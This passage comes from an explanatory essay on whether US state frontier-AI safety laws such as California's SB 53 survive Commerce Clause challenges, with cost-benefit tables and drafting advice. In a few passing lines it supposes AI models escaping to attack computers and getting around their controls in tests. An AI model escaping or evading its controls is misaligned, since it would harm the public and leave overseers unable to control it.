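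Until then, the value of the information depends on whether it could change what anyone does. Suppose lawmakers are considering a strict safety rule that would cost $500 million a year. The rule would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm if the risk from AI is high, and nothing if it is low. The lawmakers think there is a 40 percent chance that the risk is high.

- Without better information, passing the rule would save an expected $400 million a year and cost $500 million, so they should not pass it.
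- With reports that reliably showed whether the risk was high, they could pass the rule only if it was needed. The expected gain would be 40 percent of $500 million, or $200 million a year.

The reports would therefore be worth up to $200 million a year, even though filing them would not itself prevent any accidents. Real reports would be less reliable and so worth less. They would be worth nothing if lawmakers would do the same thing without them.

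California can make this argument more easily than most states because its legislature said it wanted the information to alert policymakers and perhaps regulate further. But the argument depends on companies reporting the right events. SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that it left out the Hugging Face break-in, so a challenger could reasonably ask how much California is learning. Europe has had trouble with reporting too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told Europe's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason.

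### One state and the developers outside it

Limited reach is less of a problem for California than for most states because several leading developers have their headquarters there and others sell there. Its rules may also affect developers with weaker ties to the state. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard for all their customers, much as global companies did with Europe's privacy law. Other states may also adopt similar rules. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

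Courts have disagreed about how much a gap in coverage matters. The Supreme Court thought it hardly mattered that fish could swim into Maine from New Hampshire. The judge in *Pataki* discounted New York's internet law because so much of the material came from outside the state's reach. Both positions make sense if the question is how much of the danger the law leaves untouched. Incomplete coverage makes a law's benefit smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If the developers a law covers account for 80 percent of the risk, and the law removes a tenth of that, the total risk falls by 8 percent. If they account for 30 percent, it falls by 3 percent.

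Climate rules have the same weakness, because one state's emissions are a small part of a global problem. The energy and environmental news outlet E&E News reported that *Ross* might still strengthen states' authority to make them.

More seriously, a state rule could increase the total risk. If it slowed down careful developers and a careless one elsewhere took the lead, residents might be less safe. This is unlikely with a disclosure rule, because publishing a document takes little time away from building models. The objection is much stronger against a rule that stops development.

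If California claims that its law makes developers safer everywhere, the benefit sounds bigger, but a challenger could quote that claim as evidence that California is regulating the whole country.

### Do benefits to other states count?

*MITE* weakens a state's claim to credit for protecting people outside its borders. Only 27 percent of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived in Illinois, and the law would have applied even if none of them had. White wrote that Illinois had "no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders". To the extent that the law burdened transactions outside the state, he found "nothing to be weighed in the balance" in its favour. Five justices joined this part of his opinion, so it binds lower courts.

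A court that followed *MITE* would probably not count lives saved in Texas in favour of a California law. Lives saved in California would still count in full, even if the law also saved lives in Texas.

*MITE* leaves room for a local benefit to justify a burden on a developer's work in another state, though a developer might argue otherwise. Illinois could, at least in principle, have protected its own shareholders while leaving one in Ohio free to sell. But if a model might escape and attack computers anywhere, a state can't make it safe only for its own residents, so protecting them requires burdening outsiders too.

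Later decisions have also limited *MITE*. In 1987, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Indiana's takeover law. It rejected an objection about the law's effect on shareholders in other states because the law applied only to companies incorporated in Indiana that had a substantial number of shareholders there. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1999), California's highest court considered a state law against stock market fraud. According to an excerpt published by Alexi, a legal research service, the court accepted that protecting nonresident shareholders could not offset a burden on interstate commerce. But it held that the state's interest in preventing fraud clearly outweighed any indirect burden on sales elsewhere.

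California could make a similar argument about AI, because it has an interest in preventing dangerous conduct in San Francisco, wherever the victims might be. New York and Illinois can't make that argument about models that companies train in California.

The rule in *MITE* is somewhat lopsided, because courts count a law's burdens in every state but its benefits only in the state that passed it. The trial judge in Iowa's truck case counted the extra crashes that Iowa's law caused in neighbouring states. If courts count deaths in other states against a law, it seems consistent to count lives saved there in its favour.

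The rule makes more sense when people outside the state may not want the protection. Chicago Rivet's shareholders in other states could have lost a chance to sell at a good price, and they had not elected the Illinois legislature. Hardly anyone would object to a lower risk of dying in a catastrophe, but people in other states might object to paying for it or to losing a useful model.

### A break-even calculation

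A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a frontier AI law costs developers $50 million a year. It pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by at least this much:

required reduction = yearly cost ÷ (loss from the disaster × share of the loss that counts)

| Loss from the disaster | If everyone's losses count | If only a state with 12% of the losses counts |
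|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points | About 42 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.05 percentage points | About 0.42 percentage points |

The $1 billion figure is SB 53's threshold for property damage, and 12 percent is roughly California's share of the country's population.

If the court counts only the state's own losses and the disaster costs $1 billion, the law's benefits can't cover its costs unless the chance of such a disaster is already at least 42 percent a year, which very few people would believe. For a $100 billion disaster, the law would have to reduce a 1 percent chance to about 0.58 percent, which is a lot to expect from a disclosure rule. If the court counts everyone's losses, the law only has to reduce that chance to 0.95 percent.

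We can also calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for the law to break even. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 percent and the law removes a tenth of that chance, the disaster would have to cost $50 billion, equivalent to 5,000 deaths at $10 million per life. If only 12 percent of the losses count, it would have to cost about $417 billion.

The right-hand column compares the whole country's costs with one state's benefits. If we also counted only 12 percent of the costs, the required reductions would return to 5 and 0.05 percentage points. The Pike test doesn't make that adjustment, because it compares the burden on interstate commerce with *local* benefits. But a law fails the test only if the burden is clearly excessive, so one whose benefits are slightly smaller than its costs should survive.

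This kind of calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. With these numbers, the case for the law rests almost entirely on very large disasters, and it becomes about eight times harder to make if the court ignores people in other states. The calculation also gives a judge an easier question than the chance of an AI catastrophe, which nobody knows. A judge may be able to say that a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is believable and one of 42 points is not.

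A court may still refuse to do this calculation. A company can document its compliance cost, but most of the other numbers are guesses. The answer changes a hundredfold depending on the assumed size of the disaster, so each side's lawyers could choose numbers that let their client win.

A judge might not need those numbers. The American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat* reports that Justices Sotomayor and Kagan described *Pike* in *Ross* as a test of means and ends, which they thought avoided the problem of comparing unlike things. A judge applying that test could ask whether a less burdensome rule would protect residents equally well. If one would, the more burdensome rule is hard to justify whether the yearly risk is 1 percent or one in a million.

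### Three model laws

The results depend on what kind of law a state passes. Consider three simplified laws:

- a *disclosure law*, which makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents
- an *audit law*, which also makes them hire an independent auditor every year
- a *halt law*, which lets a state official stop a developer from training a model that the official considers too dangerous.

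The table lists the predicted outcome for each law under the three main ways judges have handled disputed benefits, assuming the law treats local and outside developers alike.

| | Weigh the trial evidence (Powell in *Kassel*) | Ask what lawmakers could rationally believe (Brennan in *Kassel*) | Refuse to compare (Gorsuch in *Ross*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | State very likely wins | State very likely wins | State very likely wins |
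| Audit law | State probably wins, unless states require conflicting audits that find little | State very likely wins | State very likely wins |
| Halt law | Developer probably wins, unless the state proves a specific danger that milder rules can't control | State probably wins on the benefit, but may lose for controlling conduct elsewhere | State wins under Pike, but may lose for controlling conduct elsewhere |

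The disclosure law should survive under every approach, mainly because its burden is so small. A judge might never have to decide whether it works. The audit law is slightly more vulnerable to being struck down, since auditors cost money and several states could each require a different audit. The choice of approach makes a large difference only for the halt law.

The halt law closely resembles the Illinois law in *MITE*. White thought the most obvious burden of that law was that it let one state decide whether a takeover offer could go ahead anywhere in the country. The law set no deadline for finishing a hearing, so an official could delay an offer indefinitely. A state official who could stop a training run would have much the same power over a product that people in every state want to use.

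A court could also strike down the halt law without weighing its benefits against its burdens. Four justices in *MITE*, one short of a majority, thought the Illinois law was invalid because it directly regulated transactions outside the state. *Ross* left that objection open, so a developer in Texas could still raise it if a New York official ordered the developer to stop training. California would be in a stronger position if it halted training in San Francisco, but it would still have to justify the burden on customers in other states.

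The last column is the least certain, because Justice Barrett might consider safety and money comparable. The halt law's treatment would then be closer to that in the first column.

### The best case on each side

Developers can make their best argument by accepting the state's assumptions, including that a catastrophe is possible, and calculating the expected local benefit. Suppose a $100 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the state can reach half of that risk, its law removes a tenth of that half, and 12 percent of the losses would fall on its residents. The expected local benefit is $6 million a year. If the law costs $50 million a year, the burden is more than eight times the benefit. These assumptions are not especially unfavorable to the state, and no evidence yet shows that the law removes even a tenth of the risk the state can reach. Developers could say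 that a judge who upheld the law anyway would be letting one state run a national industry because it had described something frightening.

The state can reply that the result depends on the choice of numbers. If everyone's losses count, the same assumptions give a benefit of $50 million, equal to the cost. If the disaster costs $1 trillion, the benefit to residents alone is $60 million. The developer must prove that the burden is *clearly* excessive, and it hasn't done so when reasonable assumptions lead to such different answers. A state that waited for better numbers might get them only after a catastrophe, and some of the damage could be permanent. The developers, who know the most about these models, have also been reporting that the models are hard to control.

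The state's reply is convincing if the law is cheap to comply with. A disclosure law that lets companies reuse the same documents may cost far less than $50 million a year, and challengers have not produced good evidence that it costs more. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that these cases will depend on concrete proof of burden, not general claims about innovation. Some critics don't offer that proof. Farlow's *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, a law student's blog post, argues that a patchwork of state laws messy enough to halt AI development would almost certainly be excessive "for even the most compelling state interest". That may be true, but nobody has shown that the existing laws have stopped any development.

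The developers have the better argument against a halt law, especially one that covers training in other states. Such a law could cost them and their customers billions of dollars, and a state should need more than a debatable chance of catastrophe to justify that cost. The state would need evidence about the particular model, such as a test in which the model got around its controls and milder precautions failed.

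### How could a state strengthen its law?

A state should gather its evidence before it passes the law. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The group had already sent a draft to outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio and law professors at Stanford and New York University. The report would help a judge assess what lawmakers could rationally believe, because it shows what evidence was available to them. Illinois put no findings in its law and would have to rely more on evidence it presented in court.

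A legislature's findings should describe harm to the state's own residents, hospitals, power lines and businesses, because under *MITE* protecting people outside the state does not count as a local benefit. The findings should also give separate evidence for each danger. The legislature should promise earlier warning rather than fewer catastrophes, because earlier warning is easier to prove.

A state needs a good explanation for its exemptions. Illinois's takeover law exempted companies buying back their own shares, so Chicago Rivet could make its shareholders a rival offer without following the rules that bound MITE. White thought this undermined the state's claim to be protecting shareholders. The frontier AI laws put their main duties only on large developers, and a challenger could point out that a smaller company's model might be just as dangerous. The state could answer that small companies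 are less able to afford the paperwork and that few have the money to train a frontier model. Including that reasoning in the legislative findings would help. An exemption for companies based in the state would be far harder to defend.

The law should apply only to developers with a real connection to the state, just as Indiana's takeover law applied only to corporations with such a connection. A state could cover companies that develop models there or offer them to its residents, and exclude a company whose model reaches the state only because someone else used it. It could also accept an audit already done for another state, which would keep the burden from growing with each new law.

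To show that the law works, the state needs to collect the right data from the start, including reports of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out. Whistleblower protections would help the state learn of incidents that companies fail to report.

Lawmakers should also review the law regularly. Perault and Ramaswamy mention a 1998 child safety law that still lists fax as a way for parents to give consent. A threshold based on computing power could go out of date too if developers learn to build dangerous models with less of it.

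A state that wants the power to halt training should keep that power as narrow as possible. It could require evidence of a specific danger, make officials try milder measures first, and have any order to halt training expire within a few weeks unless a judge renews it. Even with these limits, the state would do best to apply the power only to training within its borders.
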